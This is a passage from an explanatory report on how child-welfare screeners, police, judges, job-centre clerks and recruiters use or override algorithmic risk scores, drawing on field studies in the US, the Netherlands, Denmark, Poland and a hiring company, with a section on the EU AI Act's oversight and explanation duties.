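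When researchers visited the office for a study published in 2022, a score of 18 or more meant a mandatory screen-in. A supervisor who wanted to screen out such a report had to override the tool and write down why. According to the county's April 2024 description, scores of 18 to 20 put a report under a "high-risk protocol" if a child under 16 lives in the household, and scores of 1 to 12 put it under a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven. For these reports, the software preselects the matching decision, which the supervisor can change, and staff see the name of the protocol instead of the score.

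The tool was in routine use in April 2024, but its status since then is less clear. Project Milk Carton's advocacy article *The Number That Knocks* (2026) states that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into a Pittsburgh-area tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. The article has no named author, and its claim needs confirmation from an official source.

### Guessing at the score

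Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours at the county's hotline office over two visits. They used contextual inquiry and then interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They observed 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They saw the tool used only 21 times, so much of what they report comes from the interviews.

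Most of these workers had used the tool for years but knew very little about it. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The screen showed a score or a mandatory message without reasons, and the training workers remembered had covered how to run the tool and view the score. The tool's designers and administrators deliberately limited this information because they worried that staff who knew more would game the tool by altering the data they entered to get the score they wanted.

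Without an explanation of the scores, the screeners made a game of predicting them, reading a family's history and betting on the number before they ran the tool. They also discussed puzzling scores in the open-plan office, such as a 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify, although the official procedure assigns each case to one screener and one supervisor.

Some workers tested how much a relative's records affected the score by running the tool with and without that person in the report. They could make only small changes, because the tool reads the saved report and a bigger change would leave the official record incomplete or wrong.

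By guessing and experimenting, the workers formed an understanding of the screening tool that was broadly correct but wrong in places. Kawakami and colleagues compared it with the county's published documentation.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | It gave earlier reports a positive weight |
| Contact with public services raises the score | It used some health and juvenile probation records, but had stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
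| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger children get higher scores | It gave more weight to infants, toddlers and preschool children than to teenagers |
| The current allegation makes little or no difference (some workers) | Since 2018 it had included the broad type of allegation |

Some of these mistakes could affect a decision. One supervisor thought public assistance was one of the factors behind the score, though it had not been for years. If she attributed a high score to a family's benefits, she might wrongly dismiss it.

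The experiments could also confuse people. A supervisor described running the same case more than once and seeing the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect scores, then watched one rise after new allegations went into the report. Experiences like these led some workers to consider the tool unreliable. One compared using it to religious faith because she did not know what data went into it.

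### A father in jail and parents at war

Workers said they overrode the tool mainly because of information outside the model. In one case, a high score seemed to come mostly from the child's father, whom the screener knew to be in jail and out of contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff screened the report out. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff screened the report in.

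Several screeners talked about retaliation reports, in which parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. Each report adds to the family's history and can push up the next score. One screener said the score would eventually require an investigation whatever the latest report contained. Someone who has spoken to both parents may recognise the reports as retaliation, but the model can only count them.

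Parents in a custody dispute sometimes tell the truth, and Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children to find out whether the overrides were right. But an earlier statistical study of the county's records had found that staff caught wrongly calculated scores, and the observations suggest how they could have done so.

An explanation could have helped in these cases. A screener who knows that four reports came from a feuding ex-husband does not know how much those reports contributed to a score of 18. She has a good reason to discount the score if they account for most of it, but not if it comes mainly from something else. The screen did not show which was true, so she could find out only by running another experiment.

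Giving reasons for the scores would not have settled every disagreement, because workers were often judging something different from what the tool predicted. The tool's designers wanted staff to consider a child's risk over two years, but screeners and supervisors mostly asked whether the child was safe now. One supervisor described a 15- or 16-year-old with a high score whose only reported problem was missing school. The teenager may well have had a raised chance of removal within two years, but the supervisor saw no danger that called for an investigation. Another worker pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. A list of factors might convince these workers that the score was sound and still leave them unsure how to act on it.

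### Following a score without believing it

Workers had heard about or attended monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. They didn't know whether there was an acceptable rate, but felt that they had exceeded it in some months. Some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One worker described helping a screener think through a high-scoring report with no current safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

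Having to give a written reason for overriding the tool added to the pressure. The designers hoped this would make people reflect, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When someone did reply, it was usually to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped sending feedback. Workers also believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

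Some workers may have underestimated the score's influence on them. One screener claimed the score had never changed her recommendation. While the researchers watched, she switched from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, saying that she had to recommend it. The score was below the threshold that made screening in mandatory.

This is the reverse of symbolic compliance, since some workers kept their own opinion but gave up the decision. A log would record this as adherence, which an analyst might read as a sign of trust. It also fits street-level bureaucracy theory, which predicts that workers will follow a tool when overriding it is likely to bring questions. However, all four supervisors and some screeners said the score helped when they were unsure, and one screener thought decisions had become more consistent.

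Caseworkers put pressure on the supervisors in the opposite direction. They had to investigate every report that was screened in, and sometimes complained to one supervisor about cases she had screened in because of the rule. She found these complaints hard to answer because the caseworkers could not see the score. During the visit, she screened out a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. She and three screeners wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people who had to act on them. They wanted an explanation for much the same purpose as the caseworker in the invented rent-support office, who opened one to answer a claimant on the phone, but their tool did not provide explanations.

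### What Colorado teams did with their scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of the decisions themselves, whereas Kawakami and colleagues had to rely heavily on what workers told them. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county filmed 52 of these meetings soon after it introduced a new scoring tool, and 41 recordings were usable. They cover 207 reports, which took the teams between one and 40 minutes each, with an average of about 12.

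The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, so only some of the 207 discussions included a score. Teams with access read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case, and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score. As in Allegheny County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. The tool used 460 items of data on past child-welfare contact and public benefits, but nothing from the new report.

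Teams stopped discussing a case when the score matched their decision. If a low score followed a decision to screen out, someone would remark that it "makes sense" and the team would move on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned a score that supported its decision.

Mid-range scores frustrated people. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation and turned to the tool, which gave an 8. A member said the score probably matched how they were feeling: "It's like, eh?" On another case, a caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Allegheny workers had the same trouble with scores between about 10 and 14 and generally disregarded them.

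The Colorado screen did offer some help with this, in a chart beside the score that showed the predicted removal rate at each point on the scale. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so the 8 that sounded noncommittal was fairly reassuring. Even at 20 the chance was 35%, which means the tool predicted that about two in three of the highest-scoring children would stay at home. The teams discussed the scores but never the percentages. The chart showed what a score meant but not why a family had received it, so it was not an explanation in the sense used here. But it too went undiscussed, and the transcripts can't show whether people read it and found it useless or never looked at it.

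### Explaining a disagreement away

The teams talked most when the score surprised them. They too played guessing games. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and a colleague reported a 15. The first caseworker asked about the family's history, heard that it was not too bad, and stuck with 8.

Teams usually kept their decision and looked for a reason why the tool had gone wrong, most often in the family's history. One team screened out a report despite a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another team wanted to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker there supposed that the score would have been 1 without the family's history, since the tool had no information about the injury.

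Other explanations concerned particular factors. When a report described parents who had been sober for two weeks, the team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". In a case of suspected neglect that also scored 19, a caseworker argued that the tool had missed the details of the boy's life at home. He did not seem malnourished, and "he gets soap to wash himself, even if it's small pieces". The team screened the report out.

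Some of these arguments were sound, since a tool that receives nothing from the new report can't reflect an injury described in it. Others were mistaken. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. Their three hours of training had covered where the data came from, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

The teams also raised the tool's limitations only when it disagreed with them. Yet the missing report is as much a reason to doubt a 2 as a 19, because a family with no history can get a low score on the day of a serious first incident. The teams therefore seem to have been defending their decisions more than testing the scores. The order of the meeting may have encouraged this, since accepting a surprising score meant reopening a case the whole team had just settled.

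Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important information. After they saw a score of 16, one caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and argued that nobody could rule out abuse. The second report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case, and the team had seen no need for another. After they saw a score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable with the decision, and the team contacted the colleagues on the open case and proposed combining the two. In both discussions, the score prompted people to reconsider evidence they already had but added no new facts about the cuts or the allegation.

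The two changes cannot be treated as a share of all 207 discussions, because teams without access to a score could not have changed their minds in response to one. Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many discussions included a score. They also found no significant association between scores and final decisions, but that analysis did not compare what a team decided before and after it saw the score. The transcripts are better evidence because they contain both decisions.

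The caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one joked that the research was "why they're watching us". Being observed may have made them argue more carefully than usual, though they also chatted freely about their private lives. The tool was new, and staff may have treated it differently once they were used to it.

Comparing the two counties suggests that the rules around a score have a considerable effect on whether staff defer to it. Douglas County did not require any particular decision at a high score, and its teams seldom deferred. A team worried only once that a supervisor might reverse a screen-out because of the score. Allegheny County had a mandatory threshold, a written override and a monthly count, and its workers described deferring to the score against their own judgement. But the Allegheny tool had been in use for about five years, staff there decided in pairs rather than teams,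 and the evidence came largely from interviews. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

### What the Allegheny workers asked to see

During their visits to Allegheny County, the researchers also showed workers sketches of possible changes to the tool. *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how 12 of the workers reacted to ten ideas. Not everyone had time to discuss every sketch.

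One sketch listed the factors that had influenced the score alongside facts the tool could not consider. Six of the eight workers who saw it thought it would help. A supervisor said that if the top factors had little relevance to a case, she would have better evidence for an override. A screener who had already read the whole file wanted to see only the unusual factors that had moved the score.

A bare list of factors would not have satisfied the supervisors and screeners, however. One sketch included the fact that this was the mother's fourth report. A screener immediately wanted to know what was in the reports, because all four could concern the same incident or come from neighbours who were sick of her. They also wanted to know how much each factor counted. They would still have to read the file, though a list such as "four earlier reports, father's record, two children under five" would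 tell them where to look.

The most popular idea was to let workers remove or add factors and see how the score changed. All eight who discussed it expected it to help. The screen would then have supported the experiments they were already doing with relatives. They wanted to remove dead relatives, fathers who had no contact with the child, and convictions from ten years ago.

Workers were less keen on seeing a range of likely scores. Some said they would ignore the range and use the peak. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual or that information was missing. One screener remembered a child who had serious behavioural problems but a low score. The child had been treated in another county, so the treatment did not appear in the data. A supervisor saw no need for such a warning, because she could spot missing information herself.

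Six of nine workers thought seeing how similar past cases had turned out would be at least somewhat useful. One of the six wanted facts and statistics to support her recommendations. But a supervisor rejected judging one family by another, saying, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Her objection also applies to the score, since a statistical model predicts from other families' cases.

Many of these requests are about judging the tool's output, while others are about justifying a decision to a supervisor or colleague. These purposes can conflict. For example, a supervisor who already wants to screen out a report may search the listed factors for one she can dismiss, much as the Colorado teams did without a list. The requests are also opinions about sketches, from the same workers who had complained about the existing tool, and nobody used the new displays on a real case.

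### Secrecy and gaming

The county had reason to worry about caseworkers gaming the system. The design paper cites a 2021 ethnography in which Devansh Saxena and colleagues studied child-welfare caseworkers who used simpler tools. The caseworkers adjusted what they entered into one tool, CANS, to change its result, because they felt this was the only way to regain control over their decisions.

Workers have less room to do this with the Allegheny tool, because most of its data comes directly from administrative records. But they choose the type of allegation and the people on the report. One worker, who had correctly worked out without official help that the allegation type mattered, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. This is a small example of what the county feared.

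A hypothetical case shows why a worker would game a score that her office lets her override. A report scores 18 if it includes the jailed father and 16 if it doesn't, and the supervisor wants to screen it out. She can override the 18, which requires a written explanation and adds to the monthly count of overrides, or the screener can leave the father out, and nobody will ask why. The family gets the same decision either way, but only the override leaves a reason that someone can check. If enough workers leave people out instead of overriding, the county's records will understate how often workers disagree with the tool, and similar families will get different scores depending on who took the call.

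Keeping the factors secret did not prevent the manoeuvre, though the manoeuvre is the best argument for secrecy. Workers already knew how to run a case with and without a relative. Their incentive came largely from the override process, which made disagreeing openly more trouble than quietly changing the data. The county had also published detailed documentation of the model online, so a determined worker could look up much of what the office had not taught her. Secrecy mainly affected the workers who did not look, who were left to accept or dismiss scores based on guesses.

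In the design interviews, workers proposed a way to limit gaming. Two screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original score and the adjusted one, and a supervisor wanted anyone who changed a factor to write down why. The supervisor would then see that a worker had removed the jailed father from the calculation, with a note that he was in jail. This seems better than a hidden change or an official score that everyone in the office believes is wrong. It is unclear whether workers would write useful notes, given how they felt about writing overrides.

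The argument for disclosure also relies on an effect that neither Allegheny study tested. Workers said that knowing the factors would help them decide when to trust the score, and one said she would pay more attention to it. In the laboratory, explanations often failed to help people reject bad advice, and sometimes made it more persuasive. A screener who reads that a score of 18 rests on four earlier reports might recognise a custody dispute if a phone call had revealed it. Without that call, the number of reports might just make the score more convincing to her.

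The case for showing reasons seems stronger in a tool like Allegheny's, where workers control few of the inputs, than in one like CANS, where they can change the result through what they enter. The county could reduce the remaining risk by showing the factors only after the screener finishes the report and by recording every later run.

The county's 2024 paper acknowledged that screeners understood little about how the score was calculated. It described plans for a training module on how the tool works, feedback on overrides that improved or weakened decisions, and a new display that might show several scores for different outcomes. The plans did not mention reasons for individual scores. Training could correct general mistakes, such as the belief about welfare records, if people remembered it better than the Colorado caseworkers did, but it could not tell a screener whether the score of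 18 was due to the father being in jail.

It also would not help the supervisor whose caseworkers complained. The county hides the score from caseworkers so that it won't influence their investigations. This reason is unrelated to gaming and harder to dismiss, since a caseworker who hears that a family scored 20 may expect to find abuse. A supervisor could share the facts behind a score without revealing the score, but she would first have to know those facts.

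## How police, courts and job centres justify decisions with scores

The Allegheny workers wanted help justifying decisions to their own colleagues. A judge who releases a defendant may have to answer to a victim, a newspaper and, in some places, voters. A job centre caseworker answers to the manager who pays for a training course and the unemployed person who has to attend it. Police managers want to know where to send their officers and may not ask for reasons. In each of these offices, people pass scores on to others who may never have seen the screen.

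Suppose a judge releases a man charged with burglary and tells the court that he scored low on a risk assessment. She may have intended to detain him until she saw the score and concluded that he would return for trial, in which case the score was her reason. Or she may have expected him to return all along, but not dared to release him over the victim's objections without a score to cite. The score then protected her from blame, which reverses Madeleine Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a machine. Or she may have decided from the charge sheet to release him whatever his score, then added the score as a justification because it was in the file.

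A judge can cite a score in the same words for three different reasons. The score may have changed what she believes about the defendant, it may protect her if the decision turns out to be a mistake, or she may be using it to justify a decision she had already made. In the last case, the score affects only the transcript.

### Predictions at a Dutch police station

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what happens to a prediction after someone passes it on. It is a 31-month ethnography of the Dutch police, who had built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely. The system divides the country into small squares and estimates the chance of each crime in each square from 47 variables, such as the time since the last burglary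 and the average house price. Squares with a high enough chance appear in colour on a map. The developers left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

Police managers never really looked at the map. They asked the station's intelligence officers, then low-status staff who searched databases in a back office, to turn it into a weekly overview. The map showed no reasons for its predictions, so at first the intelligence officers just relayed them. They selected every time slot in the week for four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed each prediction into a document. Managers found the list too long and too vague to act on.

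The intelligence officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show what lay behind each prediction. One of them wanted it to help him choose a response, rather than to check or defend the prediction. If CAS predicted burglaries because an area had already had many, he would suggest patrols. If the prediction came from signs of wealth in the population data, he would rather have officers warn residents to improve their locks.

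The data scientists said the system's reasoning was too complex to display. They listed the variables but did not show which ones mattered for a given prediction. Their answer is hard to accept for CAS, which used logistic regression. This method gives each variable a weight, so a developer can calculate how much each one raised or lowered a square's estimate. Correlated variables would have made this breakdown less reliable, but it could still have given the intelligence officer a rough idea of whether past burglaries or house prices mattered more.

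The intelligence officers searched the police records for reasons behind CAS's predictions. They worked out, for example, why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. A family that leaves at eight in the morning and comes home at six in the evening to a broken window can report only that the burglary happened between those times, and CAS apparently treated it as happening at eight. When the intelligence officers suggested another calculation, the data scientists defended theirs as the only scientifically proven method.

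The intelligence officers began to interpret predictions for the managers. They cut the overview from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 places to two. They deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. They also added details managers had asked for, such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or possible suspects. By adding suspects, they brought in information about individuals, which the developers had kept out of the model. The added details read like explanations, but nobody knew whether they were related to why CAS had coloured the square.

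Managers liked the new version and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their meetings. The station won an award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though burglary may have been falling for other reasons.

The intelligence officers largely stopped using CAS. They asked the local IT desk for a spreadsheet tool that showed patterns in past crimes and made no predictions. They used it to decide what the problem was, and sometimes checked whether CAS's predictions matched. They now chose what managers saw. When they had shown numbers in the past, managers had looked at their phones. Now their advice fitted on one slide, with no source given. The managers usually followed the advice on where to send officers, and still thought it came from CAS.

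Waardenburg and colleagues did not test whether this advice was better than the system's own predictions. It may have been, since the intelligence officers drew on more sources and understood local police work. But the managers could not have evaluated the advice or the predictions. A high rate of adherence at this station would have been credited to the model, even though the advice no longer came from it.

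### Resistance in American police forces and courts

Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), they argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. The Dutch case fits this argument, since the intelligence officers gained this kind of discretion without setting out to resist anything.

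The American police and court staff resisted the tools because they feared losing the skill in their work and being watched more closely by managers. Some were deliberately slow to use the tools. Others manipulated the data going into a system until its output was useless. In an earlier comparison of criminal justice and web journalism, reported by Stanford News (2017), Angèle Christin found a gap between how organisations meant people to use algorithms and how people used them.

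Symbolic compliance can leave a misleading record, because a later reader of the file may assume that the score contributed to the decision.

*The uberization of policing* found that many officers knew about errors and biases in the data behind predictions and had become sceptical, but only a few expressed reluctance to use the predictions.

### Scores in bail hearings

Judges in bail hearings cite scores openly. Within days of an arrest, a US judge decides whether to detain the defendant until trial, release them with conditions such as a curfew, or release them without conditions. A pretrial officer presents the risk score, the lawyers argue, and the judge rules. The hearing typically takes about five minutes. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them.

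One judge, called Brown in the study, said that a high score made him look for the facts behind it to see whether he agreed. But he found the score most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file, so he relied on the score when he was least likely to notice a mistake.

Judges set scores aside when they saw the case differently. Judge Garcia said she had dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score to argue for release. She ordered detention because the charge involved an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual. The tool did not account for weapons. Each objection is reasonable, but a judge who can always find something that a score omits or overweights can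 justify either decision.

Most of the hearings began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment would guide the day's decisions. Judges who went against a score also used a standard phrase, which began with "despite".

Judge Hall gave the clearest admission that judges use scores to protect themselves from criticism. He said they sometimes cite the assessment to justify a decision the victim opposes, such as releasing someone the victim wants locked up. Other judges said they feared releasing a person who then hurts someone. In one county, judges said they did not want to be in tomorrow's newspaper for a decision they made today. A newspaper is unlikely to report on a detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, so judges need this protection mainly when they release someone.

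Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. But in Judge Hall's example, the score helped him to be lenient. High scores could help judges justify detention, and low scores could make it safer for judges to release someone, but the interviews can't show how often either happens.

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. This suggests that some judges follow scores they don't fully believe. They may have wanted protection from blame, or they may have thought the data were more reliable than their own impression.

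### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument gave judges very little to cite. The state introduced it in July 2020 to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative sentence. It estimates the risk of reconviction by adding up points for age, gender, earlier convictions and a few other factors. For example, a defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none.

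An earlier version of the tool showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. After critics warned at public hearings that the tool could perpetuate racial bias, the state's sentencing commission removed the most controversial parts one by one. Judges now see only a small box on a form, which reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" means that the judge is advised to seek more information, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report, which can take 60 days or longer. Because the wording is the same for low and high risk, judges can't tell from the box which one the tool found.

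For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges about a risk assessment tool that recommends when to order a pre-sentence report. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. One judge did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. The judges also had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful. One refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks to wait for a report because a computer program had recommended it.

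Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached gave an interview. She thinks those who did probably knew more about risk assessment than most judges, so the others may have used the tool even less. The commission's analysis also found no resulting change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss thinks judges ignored the tool because of poor publicity, differences between counties in what the reports contain, and the changes the commission had made under pressure. Some judges distrusted the tool, and some wanted to see how the assessment was calculated, but she does not think distrust was the main reason they ignored it. Several were enthusiastic about other risk assessments, and most favoured using data. She also found little sign that fear of surveillance, which Brayne and Christin emphasise, was the main cause.

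Those changes also gave judges less to tell other people. In a bail hearing, a judge can announce that a defendant scored low. With "Additional Information", a judge has nothing comparable to tell a victim or a lawyer. The commission hid the score to prevent misuse, but this may have removed the part that judges elsewhere found most useful for explaining decisions in public. The two kinds of tool serve different decisions, so this comparison can't show how much the missing score mattered.

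### What job centres leave out of the record

Caseworkers in Danish job centres wanted AI to help them justify decisions to other people. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Ammitzbøll Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 caseworkers from different public services and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers saw value in AI that could strengthen their argument with managers when a client needed extra resources, or with the client when they assigned a programme. Like the Allegheny workers, they were describing a tool they hoped for, not one they had been observed using.

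Caseworkers also keep some of their reasons out of the file. *"We Would Never Write That Down"* (Petersen, Christensen, Harper and Hildebrandt, 2021) describes how caseworkers in a Danish job centre fitted unemployed people into official categories. They relied partly on informal judgements of a person's character, which they could have recorded but thought it wrong to write down. They therefore recorded reasons they were willing to defend, which were not necessarily all the reasons for their decisions.

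If a model learned from incomplete case files, its explanations could include only factors that someone had recorded. A caseworker who compared an explanation with the file might find that the two agreed perfectly, even though both left out what had decided the case.

Sometimes the need to write a justification affects the decision itself. Dutch patrol officers spent about two and a half hours of a nine-hour shift responding to incidents and three hours writing reports on them. One described composing the report in their head on the way to a call. Two others chose not to arrest a boy for disturbing public order because reporting it would be too much hassle. Officers' reasons for acting are hard to separate from their expectations about the paperwork, and the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was trained on reports like theirs.

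Polish job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 until 2019. A clerk gave each unemployed person a computerised interview, and the software assigned one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help the office could offer. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They were short of time, worried about how supervisors would react, and tended to regard the computer's result as objective.

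Clerks may agree with the profiles less often than so few changes suggest. A clerk who records the answers can influence the profile by how she phrases a question or enters a reply, much as Allegheny screeners could influence a score by leaving a relative off a report. She can also disagree with a profile and leave it unchanged.

### Evidence that would tell the uses apart

| How the official uses the score | What would show it | Closest evidence |
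|---|---|---|
| As a reason | The score changes decisions even when nobody else will see it | The two decisions that changed in the Colorado child-welfare meetings, although others could see those scores |
| As cover against blame | The score has more effect when others can see it, or when blame is more likely | Judge Hall's admission to Esthappan |
| In a reason composed afterwards | The official reaches a decision before looking at the score, keeps it, and then cites the score | The intelligence officers whom Waardenburg and colleagues observed checking CAS after they had identified a problem |

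A court could test all three by randomly assigning cases so that only the judge sees the score, the whole courtroom sees it, or nobody does. If judges use scores as reasons, their decisions should change even when only they see the score. If they use scores as cover, their decisions should change more when the whole courtroom sees it. If they only add scores to their reasons after deciding, their decisions should be the same in every group. None of the police, court and job-centre studies described here made such a comparison.

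Research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), which Esthappan cites, offers partial evidence on how blame affects judges' use of scores, because the risk of blame varied while the tool stayed the same. After police arrested a released defendant for a violent crime, local judges became more likely to override scores with harsher decisions in unrelated cases. The arrest provided no information about these other defendants, so fear of blame is a likely explanation. The finding also suggests that a low score protects a judge less when the public is already angry. But some judges may instead have become more worried about public safety.

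Interviews are weak evidence on this question because the respectable answer for a judge is that the score persuaded her. Judge Hall's admission is more believable because it doesn't flatter him, though he said only that judges "sometimes" do what he described.

An observer can see that someone composed a reason afterwards, but only by being present early enough. Waardenburg sat with the intelligence officers while they prepared their advice. A researcher who attended only the management meetings would have seen managers acting on what they took to be the algorithm's predictions, and might have reported that CAS was guiding police work.

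### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists some uses of AI in policing, courts and public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or override it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the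 high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses, including those in policing, courts and public benefits, and applies to Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter and originally applied from 2 August 2026, so it is less clear whether the delay covers it. An official could probably satisfy a careless reader of Article 86 with reasons written after the decision, but an accurate account of the system's role would have to include whether the system changed anything.

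## Hiring, lending and sales tools observed in companies

A company that rejects a job applicant seldom has to defend its decision at a hearing, as a court or a benefits office might. Most of the pressure on its staff is internal, from managers with targets to meet and from whoever chose the tool and wants it to look successful. Researchers who have spent long periods in such companies usually withhold the company's name, so outsiders can't easily check what they report.

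### A match score for job applicants

In *Hiring Algorithms*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied a large consumer-goods company they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 graduate trainee places. Between October 2018 and April 2019, they spent 726 hours observing there, sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 50 formal and informal interviews.

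MultiCo had bought a tool in which applicants played short games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. During a pilot, 40 employees with high performance ratings played the same games. The algorithm compared each applicant's traits with theirs and gave a match score, such as 95%. Recruiters in the human resources (HR) team rejected applicants whose scores fell below a threshold. The others recorded answers to video questions and then met managers in person.

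The HR team had chosen the tool to make hiring fairer and worked hard to win managers over. At every final selection panel, HR managers described a pilot finding that assessors had tended to choose extraverts, even though the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR presented this as evidence of bias. It may be, but the group was only 40 people, and MultiCo had picked them by their appraisal scores, which are also human judgements.

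Senior managers on the panel also saw a word cloud of each applicant's dominant traits. HR helped them turn it into questions, such as asking an applicant with the trait "emotionality" whether emotions had ever got in the way. The word cloud didn't show which traits raised or lowered the match score, so managers couldn't use it to judge whether the score was right.

One sales manager had hoped to hire his current intern, but the intern had failed the games. The intern took this calmly, saying that a score of 30% meant "basically I cannot concentrate" and that this was kind of true. The sales manager was furious, because he had already seen the intern do well at work. He asked how HR could explain someone impressing the human assessors but failing the AI assessment. HR answered that the process had to be consistent, which was a reason for having the rule but didn't explain the intern's score.

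HR did not apply the rule very consistently. The management programme in Germany attracted so many good applicants that recruiters could demand a score of at least 85%. They couldn't be so strict with a less popular programme in the UK, because managers there had places to fill. An applicant who missed the threshold by one point might still get through because a recruiter asked colleagues to give him a chance. Rejected applicants could not have learned any of this from even a perfect explanation of their scores, since the threshold depended on how many other people had applied.

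Applicants received a description of their traits after the games, and some didn't recognise themselves in it. One was so upset that he demanded MultiCo delete his data, which it did.

A few months after the launch, the analytics team found that some applicants had skipped the algorithm's filter. One of them was the only person to get an offer from the sales programme in Spain, and his scores would have led to a rejection. Later, the analytics manager presented figures showing that human assessors had turned down applicants with match scores of 92%. When the HR manager asked whether the AI assessment actually worked, the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did.

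To settle that argument, they needed to know how well people performed after joining, including some whom the algorithm or the assessors would have rejected. More detail about the scores would not have settled it, and job offers show only that the assessors liked a candidate.

Some managers began to look for qualities they thought the tool missed. One worried about hiring only leaders and so also watched whether applicants let others speak. Whether this helped depends on what the algorithm favoured, and the managers seem to have been guessing at that, much as the Allegheny call screeners did.

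Recruiters have more influence while developers are still building a tool. Developers at a large international organisation tried to exclude hiring experts from the process, expecting the data to reveal what the experts had missed. Over two years, working on the system made both groups reconsider how they recognised a good candidate. The developers repeatedly removed the experts' knowledge and put it back, and ended with a practice that relied on both that knowledge and the data. In *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, van den Broek (2022) similarly concludes from a three-year ethnography of a hiring vendor and its main client that organisations keep renegotiating what such a tool does after they adopt it.

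Teaching material from VU Amsterdam reports that a complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs failed because it didn't fit the way recruiters worked, while a simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded. The account is brief, but the simpler tool may have succeeded because recruiters could check a suggestion by reading the candidate's CV, without knowing how the software chose the candidate.

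More recent work suggests that companies still treat fairness as something to negotiate. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2025), in *New Research on AI and Fairness in Hiring*, argue that AI often changes what people in a company mean by fair hiring. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* describes interviews in which people raised the danger of discrimination, then discussed audits or human review as ways to keep using the tools. But a promise of human review doesn't show how much the reviewer can find out about a particular score. MultiCo's HR team had also counted on human involvement at every step, but reviewers there could find out very little about individual scores.

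### Loan decisions that staff could not change

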